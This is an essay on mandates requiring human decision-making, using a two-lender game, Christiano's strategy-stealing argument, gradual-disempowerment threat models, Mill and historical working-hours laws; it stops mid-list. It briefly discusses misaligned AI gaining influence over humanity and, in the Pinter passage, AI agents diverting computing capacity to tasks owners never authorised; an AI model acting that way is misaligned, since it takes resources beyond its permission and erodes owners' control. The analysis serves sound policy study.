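# Requiring Human Decision-Making of Everyone: Collective Mandates and the Competitive Cost of Not Delegating to AI

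## Why keeping people in decisions can cost a principal its position

A human-involvement mandate is a rule that requires all competitors in a field to have humans make, approve or review certain decisions. Interest in such rules has grown as AI systems have become able to make decisions people used to make, such as who gets a loan or which target a weapon strikes. One of the main arguments for mandates is that a person, firm or state that wants to keep humans in a decision may be unable to do so without falling behind rivals that hand the same decision to a machine.

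Suppose two lenders compete for the same borrowers. One employs loan officers who read and decide on each application. The other lets an AI system decide, and answers most applicants within minutes. The second lender has a smaller payroll, so it can offer a slightly lower rate, and applicants in a hurry try it first. The first lender's owners may believe that applicants should get an answer from a person, but if they keep their loan officers for that reason, they will probably lose market share each year.

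Each lender here is a *principal*, meaning a person, firm or state on whose behalf someone makes a decision, and who may hand that decision to an AI. *Delegation* means letting an AI system make a decision that a human would otherwise make. The *competitive penalty* is the position a principal loses to rivals because it keeps humans in decisions and they do not. The *absolute cost* of human involvement, such as slower answers or more bad loans, remains even when every competitor bears it, so a mandate that bound both lenders would remove only the penalty.

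### How far lenders have already gone

Some real lending closely resembles the second lender's. Upstart, a US company that supplies AI lending models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives the share for the third quarter of 2025 as 91%. Neither figure covers what employees of the partner banks do.

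Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports revenue of $364.7 million for the three months to June 2026, up about 42% from $257.3 million a year earlier. Automation can't explain all of that growth, since Upstart had already automated most of its lending by 2025. An AI lender can also misjudge its borrowers while growing quickly. The same filing forecasts that most personal loans from several past quarters, including all those from spring 2023 to early 2024, will earn less than their target returns.

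Speed alone may be enough to put a principal that doesn't delegate to AI at a competitive disadvantage, even if the AI's judgement is no better. Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, describes an agent at the bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. A rival without such an agent keeps its applicants waiting longer, even if people at both banks make the final decision.

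Outside quick consumer loans, AI still supports lending decisions more than it makes them. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos before a group of bankers sees the request, often without updating their own rules to match. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes AI agents taking on more mortgage work, cutting application times and handling routine servicing. The law somewhat slows the shift to AI. The SAFE Act, the US statute on licensing mortgage loan officers, does not require a licence for an AI loan officer, but Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, notes that other laws and the regulators still call for a responsible person.

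### The strategy-stealing assumption

The worry behind mandates is that principals who keep people in decisions will lose not only customers to faster rivals but also influence across the whole economy and between states, until their preferences count for very little. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) offers a way to think about when that would happen.

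If AI systems with aims of their own control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, Christiano writes, one might hope that humans will determine what happens to about 99% of resources in the long run. Christiano takes the symmetry argument for this from Jessica Taylor, in which the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems have. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, each should end up with the same share as the AI systems, leaving humans with 99 of the 100 equal shares.

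The argument depends on the words "as effectively", which the strategy-stealing assumption supports. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a player in a symmetric game can sometimes adopt the opponent's strategy. For most ways of gathering resources, copying looks easy because the humans' AI can do whatever the rival AI does while the humans keep the proceeds.

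Copying of this kind requires AI that works for the humans who own it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined an *aligned* system as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. A *misaligned AI* pursues aims that its principal did not intend and would reject. If people can build powerful AI but cannot align it, they have no AI that will do the copying for them, and Christiano ranks this first among eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true, and treats the possible failures as a list of things to worry about.

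### The eleventh failure

The last item on the list, "Other preferences", is the one that matters for the two lenders. People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI with 1% of resources devotes all of it to gaining influence, while the humans devote a tenth of theirs. The humans then use 9.9 units to the AI's 1, and the AI's share of influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could partly recover, for instance by taxing savers.

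Christiano is less sure about preferences about how to acquire resources. An agent without such scruples could outcompete agents who have them. If the scruples are strong, he writes, they probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to suppress agents without them.

A wish to keep humans in decisions is a preference of this sort. The first lender could match the second by copying its strategy, but that would mean taking the decision away from the loan officers, which the owners object to. They can copy the rival's marketing, data sources and pricing model, but not the step that produces most of the speed.

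If the owners keep loan officers only to catch mistakes, they can delegate without regret once the AI makes fewer mistakes than the officers do. The eleventh failure applies to principals who would want a person to decide even then. They may think they owe it to the applicant, or they may fear what would happen to a society that no longer needs people to make its decisions.

Perfect alignment doesn't remove the competitive disadvantage of principals that keep people in decisions. Suppose two lenders have AI systems that try to do exactly what their owners want, and only the first lender's owners want a loan officer to make each decision. The second lender's system approves and refuses loans all day, while the first lender's system prepares each file and then waits for the loan officer.

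In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the general point that the content of a principal's goals can put it at a competitive disadvantage. A principal who refuses to lie, for example, is at a disadvantage against one who lies, however well its AI follows instructions. Getting an AI system to pursue a chosen goal may also put a principal at a disadvantage, but better alignment techniques could in principle eliminate it.

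Competing first and indulging one's preferences afterwards does not work for a principal that values human decision-making itself. Carlsmith describes a common picture of the future in which AI systems do all the competitive work on behalf of human values, then bring back the proceeds for people to use as they please. He illustrates the separation with a parent who hires a security guard. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Someone who wants a garden or a comfortable old age gives up nothing under this arrangement, but the owners of the first lender do, because they value having people decide and the arrangement has already handed the decisions to AI.

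Christiano expects these complications to be small. He thinks people's short-term preferences will mostly be compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources, though he says he is not confident. The size of the complications probably depends on how much decision-making a principal reserves for humans. A lender gives up little if a person reviews only refusals, but it gives up speed on every loan if a person decides every application.

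### When a small gap compounds

Suppose the two lenders start at the same size, but the first grows only 5% a year because it keeps its loan officers, while the second grows 8%. After 20 years the first has grown by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, and the second by 1.08²⁰, or about 4.66. The first then has about 36% of their combined size, and after 40 years it has about 24%.

The first lender never shrinks during those 40 years. Its owners see higher profits every year, and may not notice that it is losing its position until the second lender starts setting the terms for everyone in the market.

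Both growth rates are illustrative, and the result depends on the gap between them lasting. If delegation gave the second lender a single gain of 10% in size and the two then grew at the same rate, the first lender's share would settle at about 48%. Its share keeps falling only if delegation keeps the second lender growing faster year after year. That could happen if the second lender reinvests its savings, or if AI systems keep improving at the work while loan officers stay about as good as they are. It might not happen if, for example, enough borrowers will pay more to deal with a person.

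### Institutions that stop needing people

So far the losses fall on those who hold the preference. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that everyone else has a stake too. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well. People steer institutions deliberately, through votes and purchases, and institutions have needed people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

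About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output. Firms have had to please consumers, who have had money to spend largely because firms had to hire them. States have depended on citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers, who can refuse orders. The closest test case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue. Its government depends less on its citizens and can become more independent of their wishes. The test is only partial, because even a rentier state needs human police and officials, and an AI-run state might not.

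A principal can lose its position without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI, and perhaps to become uncompetitive. Existing law adds to the pressure, since employing a person brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions that have few equivalents for AI. People also stop training for a job once they expect it to be automated, so the first lender might struggle to find good loan officers.

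80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from a career-advice nonprofit, illustrates the sequence with a financial firm whose AI trading systems outcompete human traders. The early adopter sees only success, which encourages its competitors to follow. Later, a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice may see the share price fall sharply because the AI had the better strategy. By then, keeping humans in charge costs far more than it would have at the start.

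States face similar pressure. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems will conclude that AI should replace the operators, and refusing to adopt it may look irresponsible.

This argument is about where incentives lead, and its last step, permanent loss of human control, is the least certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that individually reasonable acts of delegation can add up to a loss of human control, but argues that dependence on AI does not necessarily cause it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or withdraw the authority, as shareholders do with managers. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. 80,000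 Hours is very uncertain how likely that is, and one objection it lists is that advanced AI may help people avoid it.

### Are mandates only a stopgap?

Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy, along with limits on AI autonomy, taxes on AI-generated revenue and cultural norms that favour human influence. They do not expect these measures to last, because such measures often sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. The measures also work badly when only some countries adopt them, since the most powerful economies might then be the ones whose populations have the least say. Success would need international coordination under growing pressure. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI influence will probably serve "mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way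 to more lasting solutions.

They base this judgement on reasoning about incentives and cite no history of earlier mandates. By the same reasoning, if the temptation to evade a mandate grows with the value it sacrifices, a mandate that sacrifices little should face little evasion and last longer than one that sacrifices a lot. Requiring a person to confirm each mortgage refusal, for example, sacrifices much less than requiring one to approve every trade a bank makes.

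Carlsmith is more sceptical about preserving a role for human workers. He expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive for almost every task as technology approaches its limits. He says that keeping it important to the economy over the long term would take "serious massive constraints on competition", and he does not think that is the right path. He doesn't explain why in the talk, but he warns elsewhere in it that attempts to constrain competition can end in stagnation or totalitarian control. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of constraint, at least against agents that want only to grow and consume. A mandate can also be much narrower than the policy he rejects, since a society could let AI do nearly all of its work and still reserve a few kinds of decision for people.

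Carlsmith also distinguishes two situations that call for different remedies. In an arms race, every party would prefer that they all had smaller arsenals, so a credible agreement gives each of them what it wants. An agreement offers much less when a rival's advantage comes from its values, because that rival may not want to stop. The second lender could be in either situation. Its owners may have given up their loan officers reluctantly, because other lenders were doing so, and would welcome a rule that let them hire people again. Or they may never have cared who decides, in which case a mandate would take away their advantage and give them nothing they want in return.

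## The argument for binding everyone at once

If both lenders gave up their loan officers reluctantly, a rule that made both hire them back could leave each better off. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. Principals value human involvement in certain decisions.
2. A principal that keeps humans in those decisions while its rivals delegate loses ground.
3. Most principals would keep humans in those decisions if their rivals did too.
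4. A rule that binds all competitors removes the loss relative to rivals.

A mandate can therefore give owners something they want but cannot get alone. Whether the premises hold in a given market depends on how much owners value human decisions, what those decisions cost, and how many customers owners lose by relying on them.

### A game for two lenders

Suppose each lender makes a profit of 10 when both keep their loan officers. Delegating saves a lender c = 1. A lender that delegates alone also takes t = 4 in profit from its rival, because it answers faster and charges less. The owners of each lender would give up as much as v = 3 in profit to have people decide, so a lender's payoff is its profit, plus 3 if people make its decisions. The table gives the first lender's payoff, then the second's.

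| | Second lender keeps humans | Second lender delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First lender keeps humans** | 13, 13 | 9, 15 |
| **First lender delegates** | 15, 9 | 11, 11 |

If the second lender keeps its loan officers, the first gets 15 by delegating and 13 by not delegating. If the second delegates, the first gets 11 by delegating and 9 by not delegating. Delegating is better by 2 in both cases, and the second lender faces the same choice. Both therefore delegate and get 11 each, although each would have got 13 if both had kept their loan officers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which one choice is better for each player whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had chosen differently.

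More generally, delegating is the better reply to a rival that keeps humans if 10 + c + t is greater than 10 + v. It is the better reply to a rival that delegates if 10 + c is greater than 10 − t + v. Both conditions reduce to v < c + t. The lenders prefer the outcome where both keep humans if 10 + v is greater than 10 + c, or v > c. So they are in a prisoner's dilemma when

c < v < c + t,

which here is 1 < 3 < 5. If the owners valued human decisions at 6, they would keep their loan officers even while losing customers, and would need no rule. If they valued them at 0.5, they would rather delegate even if they had no rivals. The range between the two limits is as wide as t, so fiercer competition puts more principals in the dilemma.

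A mandate raises each lender's payoff from 11 to 13. It removes t, because neither lender can take the other's customers by delegating. It does not remove c, because each lender still pays its loan officers, so its profit is 10 when it could have been 11. The whole gain is in v, which does not appear in any accounts, so premise 1 is hard to check. A lender's support for a mandate is weak evidence for the premise, because a lender with poor AI might profess a belief in human judgement mainly to stop a rival with better AI from taking its customers.

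The mandate also leaves each lender with a reason to cheat. A lender that secretly delegates while the other complies gets 15 instead of 13, a gain of c + t − v = 2. The mandate holds only if the expected penalty is larger than 2.

Better AI makes this worse from both directions, because it raises c:

| Saving from delegation (c) | Each lender's gain from the rule (v − c) | Gain from cheating (c + t − v) |
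|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to t, so as the rule becomes less valuable to the lenders, the gain from cheating rises by the same amount. Once c passes 3, the lenders would rather both delegate, and those that had asked for the mandate would start asking for its repeal. This is one way mandates could work for a while and then give way, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. It assumes that v stays at 3, but people might come to value human decisions more as they become rarer, or less as they get used to doing without them.

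### Mill's nine-hour day

The argument is much older than AI. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the economist John Stuart Mill listed it among the exceptions to his general rule that governments should leave people alone. He wrote that people sometimes need the law to give effect to their own judgement of their interests, because they can act on that judgement only together.

Mill supposes that cutting the factory day from ten hours to nine would leave wages as high, or nearly as high, and that the workers know this. A worker who refuses the tenth hour while others work it will either find no job or lose a tenth of his wages. It is therefore against his interest to go first, however sure he is that shorter hours would be good for workers as a class.

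Mill thought that even an agreement among all the workers would not be enough unless public opinion enforced it about as strictly as a law. If nearly everyone stopped at nine hours, someone who worked ten would get the old ten hours' wages for the first nine and another hour's wages on top. The more people kept to the rule, the more each could gain by breaking it. In the game with two lenders, by contrast, delegating gains 2 whatever the rival does. If Mill is right about larger groups, a mandate needs its strongest enforcement when almost everyone is obeying it.

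Mill considered a less strict arrangement, in which short hours became the custom but anyone could work longer. He thought this the best outcome if it could last. But he expected so many people to choose the extra hour that the higher hourly wage would disappear, and the rest would then have to work ten hours to earn what they used to. A voluntary label for lenders that use loan officers could fail in the same way if enough lenders went without it.

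Mill's claim was that if each worker would be better off with nine hours provided that all the others did the same, a legal penalty may be the only way to get them all to nine hours. He left open whether shorter hours would leave wages unchanged, which he said depended partly on whether the goods would lose any of their markets. He also said that he was not expressing an opinion in favour of a nine-hour law, "which I certainly should not, in present circumstances, recommend".

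### A rival that does not share the value

Now suppose the second lender's owners do not care who decides, so their v is 0. Without a mandate, both lenders delegate and get 11 each, as before. Under a mandate, the first gets 13 and the second gets 10, so the first is better off by 2 and the second is worse off by 1.

The two versions of the game match the two situations Carlsmith distinguishes, the arms race and the contest in which one side's values give it the advantage. He thinks writers on competition too often confuse these situations.

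Carlsmith's extreme case of a rival whose values give it the advantage is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to consume resources and expand. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Carlsmith thinks one could bargain even with an AI that wanted only paperclips, because it would need leftover resources to make them, whereas a locust-like agent would have no use for the resources a truce saved.

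The indifferent lender wants profit, so the lender that values human decisions could pay it to accept the rule. Any payment between 1 and 2 would leave both better off. In a market with many lenders, suppose a share q value human decisions at v, the rest do not care, and a mandate costs each lender c. The average gain from the mandate is then qv − c. With v = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of the lenders have to care before the winners could compensate the losers. But a mandate does not itself include any such payment, so the indifferent lenders have a reason to fight it even when the total gain is large.

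Payments work less well between states that care about being ahead of each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an AI arms race in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. If ψ is 1, whatever one state gains in security the other loses, and a payment that strengthens the rival does as much harm as good. A pause that both observe does not change their relative position, but it lowers the risk of misaligned AI. The paper describes that risk as lying in the future and defeat by a rival as immediate, and concludes that rational states will cut safety to the minimum. By the same reasoning, two states would gain from a mandate on military decisions only if they gave real weight to the danger they share.

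### Reasons for an indifferent firm to want a limit

A firm that sees no value in human decisions might still want a common limit on delegation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market in which firms automate more than is good for their own profits, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, and the firms in the sector together lose ℓ in sales. With N equal firms, the one that replaced the worker bears only ℓ/N, and its rivals bear the rest.

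Each firm keeps automating until the saving no longer covers its own share of lost sales plus the cost of fitting AI into harder and harder tasks. A parameter k sets how steeply that last cost rises. The firm ends up automating a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas (s − ℓ)/k would maximise the firms' combined profit. The excess is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k,

which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms. In one illustration AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the sector's goods. Firms in a highly competitive market then automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

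If integrating AI costs nothing and s is smaller than ℓ, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Every firm replaces its whole workforce, and every firm earns less than if none had. With the spending and income figures above, ℓ is 35% of the wage, so s is smaller than ℓ only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage. If AI costs less, the firms would jointly choose some automation, but less than competition produces.

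In the two-lender game, an effect like this could win over the lender whose v is 0. If universal delegation cost each lender 2 in lost business, that lender would get 9 when both delegated and 10 under a mandate. But loan officers are a tiny fraction of a lender's borrowers, and people don't spend half their income on loans. The effect is more plausible for the whole economy than for one industry, so it does little to support a mandate that covers only lending decisions. It also disappears if displaced workers soon find jobs that pay as well, and reverses if the new jobs pay better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that workers will find such jobs soon, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses.

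Better AI makes the problem worse in their model. If AI also raises output, each firm expects to win customers from the others by automating further. When all of them do it, the gains cancel out and the excess automation grows.

They favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals. In the two-lender game, any tax on delegation above 2 would keep both lenders' loan officers in place, as a mandate would. But if AI improved so that delegation saved 4 instead of 1, a lender facing a tax of 3 would pay it and delegate, while a mandate would still forbid delegation. The choice between a tax and a mandate therefore depends on whether one thinks human decisions are worth only a certain amount or that a person should decide whatever it costs.

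Other models give different results on whether competition leads to too much use of AI. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), investment institutions choose between AI and human-driven strategies, and more of them choose AI than would be best for society. The AI users' excess returns add up to zero, but each keeps upgrading because it would fall behind if it stopped. The results in Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) are mixed. His firms hand computing capacity to AI agents that may divert some of it to tasks the owners never authorised, which raises the risk of a loss to everyone. The market may invest too much in AI in a one-sector economy, but in a two-sector example it invests too little in one of the sectors. Competition alone therefore does not show that firms are delegating too much, and the case for a mandate has to be made market by market.

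### How much ground a lone principal loses

Premise 2 can also fail. With v = 3 and c = 1, the lenders are in a prisoner's dilemma only if t is more than 2. If a lone delegator took less than that, each lender would keep its loan officers without being told to.

There are some reasons t might be small, or might shrink. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, AI systems tend to pick up the same signals, while human investors judge independently of one another. AI gives institutions an advantage when few of them use it, and some of that advantage disappears as more do. An investor who kept human analysts might therefore lose the most ground early on. This probably applies only partly to lending. A bank whose loan officers notice good borrowers that every AI system rejects would benefit in the same way, but its applicants would still wait longer.

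Restraint can also attract people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic, the AI company he runs, because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. Amodei is describing his own company, and he accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". He also calls for legislation in the same essay, so he evidently does not expect good examples to be enough. A small lender with loan officers is less able to attract people than a leading AI company, though it might attract borrowers who have had a bad experience with a machine.

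A third possibility is that the principals are in a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and prefers not to if the other doesn't. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models' strategic behavior, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt but races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas. The lenders would be in a stag hunt if most of the borrowers who left the slower lender gave up on borrowing, so that a lone delegator gained only 1 from its rival's loss of 4. The lone delegator would then get 12, less than the 13 it gets when both keep their loan officers. The lone holdout would still get 9, less than the 11 it would get by delegating too.

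The two games call for different rules. In the stag hunt, each lender prefers to comply if it is confident that the other will, so a published standard with honest reporting might be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence makes no difference, because each lender does better by delegating whatever the other does.

### Why not a private agreement?

Even if competitors all want to keep humans in their decisions and promise each other to do so, in a prisoner's dilemma each still gains just as much by breaking the promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add several practical obstacles. Firms cannot see how much their rivals have automated. Investments in AI are hard to reverse, so by the time a lender discovers that its rival has been using AI for a year and retaliates, the rival has already gained the customers. If only M of the N firms join an agreement, those firms still automate too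 much by ℓ(1 − M/N)/k, because they ignore the harm to firms outside it. A government, unlike a rival, can compel every firm to take part and can demand payroll and purchasing records.

AI developers have a harder time seeing what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which research creates a risk of disaster for everyone. It assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, when the firm deploys them, so members of a private pact would learn late that one of them had broken it.

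Private agreements may also be illegal. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of that automation. The statement is about the speed of AI development, not human decision-making, but it is close to premises 2 and 3. On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

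Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, by the Associated Press reporter Kaitlyn Huamani (2026), they allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, which would make subscriptions worth less. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. They cite the employees' statement as a sign that the coordination began months earlier.

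These are allegations, and public replies to an essay may not amount to an agreement. But if the two lenders privately agreed to keep their loan officers, borrowers would wait longer and pay slightly more than under competition, and a borrower could sue on much the same grounds. The lenders' good motives might not protect them.

The companies' leaders disagreed about how much legal cover they needed. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the work did not have to wait for an exemption or legislation. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, so their case is compatible with a public mandate, even one with the same content as the private agreement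 they attack. Such a mandate may be hard to get, since President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

A private agreement also raises the question of who would write it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology critic Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has the most to gain from terms that hold everyone in their current positions. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about the article, Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between bank regulators and the independent evaluators that Anthropic has invited in. He argues that bank regulators have an effect because the government can seriously penalize a bank that ignores them.

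## Limits on working hours

The longest-running rules of this kind limit working hours. Like the two lenders, employers and workers who want a shorter day may lose customers or a job if they shorten it alone. *Labor, Leisure, and Law* (Kovvali and Masur, 2025) gives the example of a service firm that protects its staff's rest and loses clients to rivals whose staff answer at any hour. Legislators have been trying to remove that disadvantage for two centuries.

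### How the Factory Acts came to bind

Britain's first Factory Act, in 1802, covered only parish apprentices, the poor children whom local authorities sent to work in cotton and woollen mills. For thirty years Parliament left enforcement to local magistrates, so mill owners could in effect choose whether to comply. An Act of 1833 created posts for four inspectors, who had the right to enter any working cotton mill. Their assistants did not get that right until 1844.

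The Acts did not explicitly limit men's hours, but in practice they came to do so. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 set a ten-hour day in textile mills for women and for people aged 13 to 18. A mill could hardly run without them, so both sides in Parliament expected the men to stop at the same time. But the Act limited only each person's hours, so an owner could keep the mill running longer by staggering shifts. In 1850 Parliament tightened the rules on when women and young people could work. According to "The Working Day", a chapter of Karl Marx's *Capital*, the new legal week was 60 hours, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays with an hour and a half for meals, and from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Saturday with half an hour for breakfast. Later in the century, men in textiles and pottery almost always worked exactly the hours the law prescribed, according to *The Regulation of the Hours of Labour* by the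 socialist reformer Sidney Webb.

Some owners cheated a few minutes at a time. Factory inspectors, whose reports Marx quotes, described an owner who started a quarter of an hour early, finished a quarter of an hour late and took half an hour a day out of the meal breaks. With another 40 minutes on Saturday, he gained 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, about 9% on top of the legal 60 hours. Over a year that came to 27 working days.

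During the slump of 1857–58, the inspector Leonard Horner counted 122 abandoned mills in his district and 143 more standing idle, yet others were still working past the legal hours. Horner thought that bad trade itself tempted unscrupulous owners to break the law for extra profit. Firms might likewise be most inclined to evade a human-involvement mandate when they are short of money.

The Acts worked best in large factories, which inspectors could easily find. Webb wrote that the small workshops of East London "utterly" baffled the inspectors, and that the worst places were often the hardest to discover. The skilled trades had mostly won a fixed working week of their own, but overtime largely cancelled the benefit. The nine-hour day became a way of calculating wages, and people went on working after the nine hours were up.

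Even so, several leading opponents of the Acts changed their minds, including William Gladstone and Sir James Graham. In 1861 the economist William Newmarch called the limits "wholly successful" and credited them with making Lancashire more prosperous and orderly. Webb collected these tributes while campaigning for an eight-hour law, and they do not separate the effect of the Acts from the other causes of Lancashire's growing wealth. Still, they suggest that the absolute cost of shorter hours was much lower than opponents had feared.

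Webb and Marx disagree about why the Acts passed. Webb endorses Mill's argument that only a law can assure each competitor that the others will keep the same hours. Marx describes a class struggle in which a state run by capitalists and landlords gave way to a threatening workers' movement and to the fear that overwork was exhausting the population. If Marx is right, the Acts are poor evidence that competitors will ask for a common rule, because the mill owners had to be forced. Some workers had to be forced too. Potters customarily worked very long hours for four days and took the next two off, and Webb says Parliament deliberately designed an Act of 1864 to stop this.

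The pressure for a mandate on lending might also come mainly from people other than the lenders, such as loan officers or rejected applicants. Such a mandate could still succeed, but it would need stronger enforcement than one that most lenders wanted.

### The rat race in law firms

Long hours also persist among well-paid people with other options. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, collected data from two large law firms and concluded that associates, the junior lawyers who hope to become partners, work inefficiently long hours. Partners share the firm's income, so each gains from hard-working colleagues. They cannot directly observe how willing an associate is to work hard, so they look at billable hours when deciding on promotions. Associates know this and work longer to seem more willing.

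Suppose keen associates would like to work 50 hours a week and reluctant ones 40, but a reluctant associate would work up to 60 to share in the profits of a firm full of keen ones. A firm that wants only keen partners has to demand more than 60 hours. Its keen associates then work over ten hours more than they would like to show that they are not reluctant. A firm that asked for only 50 hours would fill up with reluctant associates, so no firm can easily cut its hours alone. A law that capped the week at 50 hours would let keen associates work the hours they prefer, but firms could no longer use long hours to tell the two kinds apart.

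Landers and colleagues also surveyed lawyers about what counts towards promotion. Bleakley (1997), in *Rat Race*, reports that partners put the quality of an associate's work first and willingness to work hard second. About a third of the partners considered hours a very important indicator of quality. Associates thought hours mattered more than anything else. Because quality is hard to judge, partners may rely on hours more than they admit. But if associates are wrong about what partners want, a firm could shorten its hours by telling them so, without a law limiting them.

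The best evidence that rivalry keeps hours long would be law firm associates who turn down shorter hours for themselves alone but accept them if their colleagues' hours fall too. A wish for shorter hours is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what prevents them. ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches* reported an online survey of 2,377 associates, of whom 84.2% would accept lower pay for lower hours requirements. The survey was unscientific, and overworked lawyers may have been more likely to answer it. US census data for 1990 fit the rivalry explanation somewhat better. Young professionals worked longer where there were many others in the same occupation, and the effect was twice as large for them as for the middle-aged. Part of the reason, though, is that hard workers tend to move to big cities.

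Another explanation is that long hours are useful because they help firms learn which associates would make good partners. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) assumes that nobody knows this at the start, including the associates themselves. The more work associates do, the more a firm learns about them. If good partners are far more productive than merely competent lawyers, heavy workloads are worthwhile, and a cap on hours would leave firms with fewer good partners.

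Barlevy and Neal support this with the careers of lawyers who have spent about ten years in private firms. Those who leave the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rises. But an associate who had worked long hours just to look committed would do the same once promotion was no longer possible, so the pattern also fits the rat race.

Kovvali and Masur also identify causes of long hours that don't involve competition between workers. Salaried staff may accept extra hours because changing jobs is hard, and many people overestimate how much happier a higher income will make them. Lenders could likewise hand decisions to AI because they overrate it. In that case, better information might be enough to persuade them to bring the loan officers back.

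### Europe's 48-hour week

The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime. It also requires 11 consecutive hours of rest a day and four weeks of paid leave a year. But it lets each member state allow an opt-out, under which an individual worker may agree to work more than 48 hours a week on average. The worker must consent freely and in advance, and the employer may not penalise anyone who refuses.

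The European Commission's *Report on the implementation by Member States of Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023) lists 15 states that allow the opt-out. Bulgaria, Estonia, Cyprus and Malta allow it in every sector, and the other 11 only in jobs with a lot of on-call time, such as health care and emergency services. Twelve states do not use it, including Czechia, which ended it for health services in 2020, and Latvia, which ended it for doctors in 2022. National data on how many people have opted out are scarce, according to Eurofound's *Opting out of the European Working Time Directive*.

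When workers compete by working long hours, letting individuals opt out of the limit could undo it. Ambitious workers would opt out to look committed, and anyone who refused would then look less committed. A worker who never got a promotion would struggle to prove that refusing was the reason. Mill expected a short working day with voluntary exceptions to collapse in much the same way. EPSU, the European federation of public-service unions, wants the individual opt-out abolished, according to its statement *Commission analyses reveal gaps in working time protection*.

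A mandate on lending would have the same problem if borrowers could waive their right to a human decision, since lenders could offer lower rates to those who did.

The Directive has other gaps:

- **Second jobs.** Seven states, including Spain and Poland, apply the limits to each contract separately, so a person with two 40-hour jobs is within the law.
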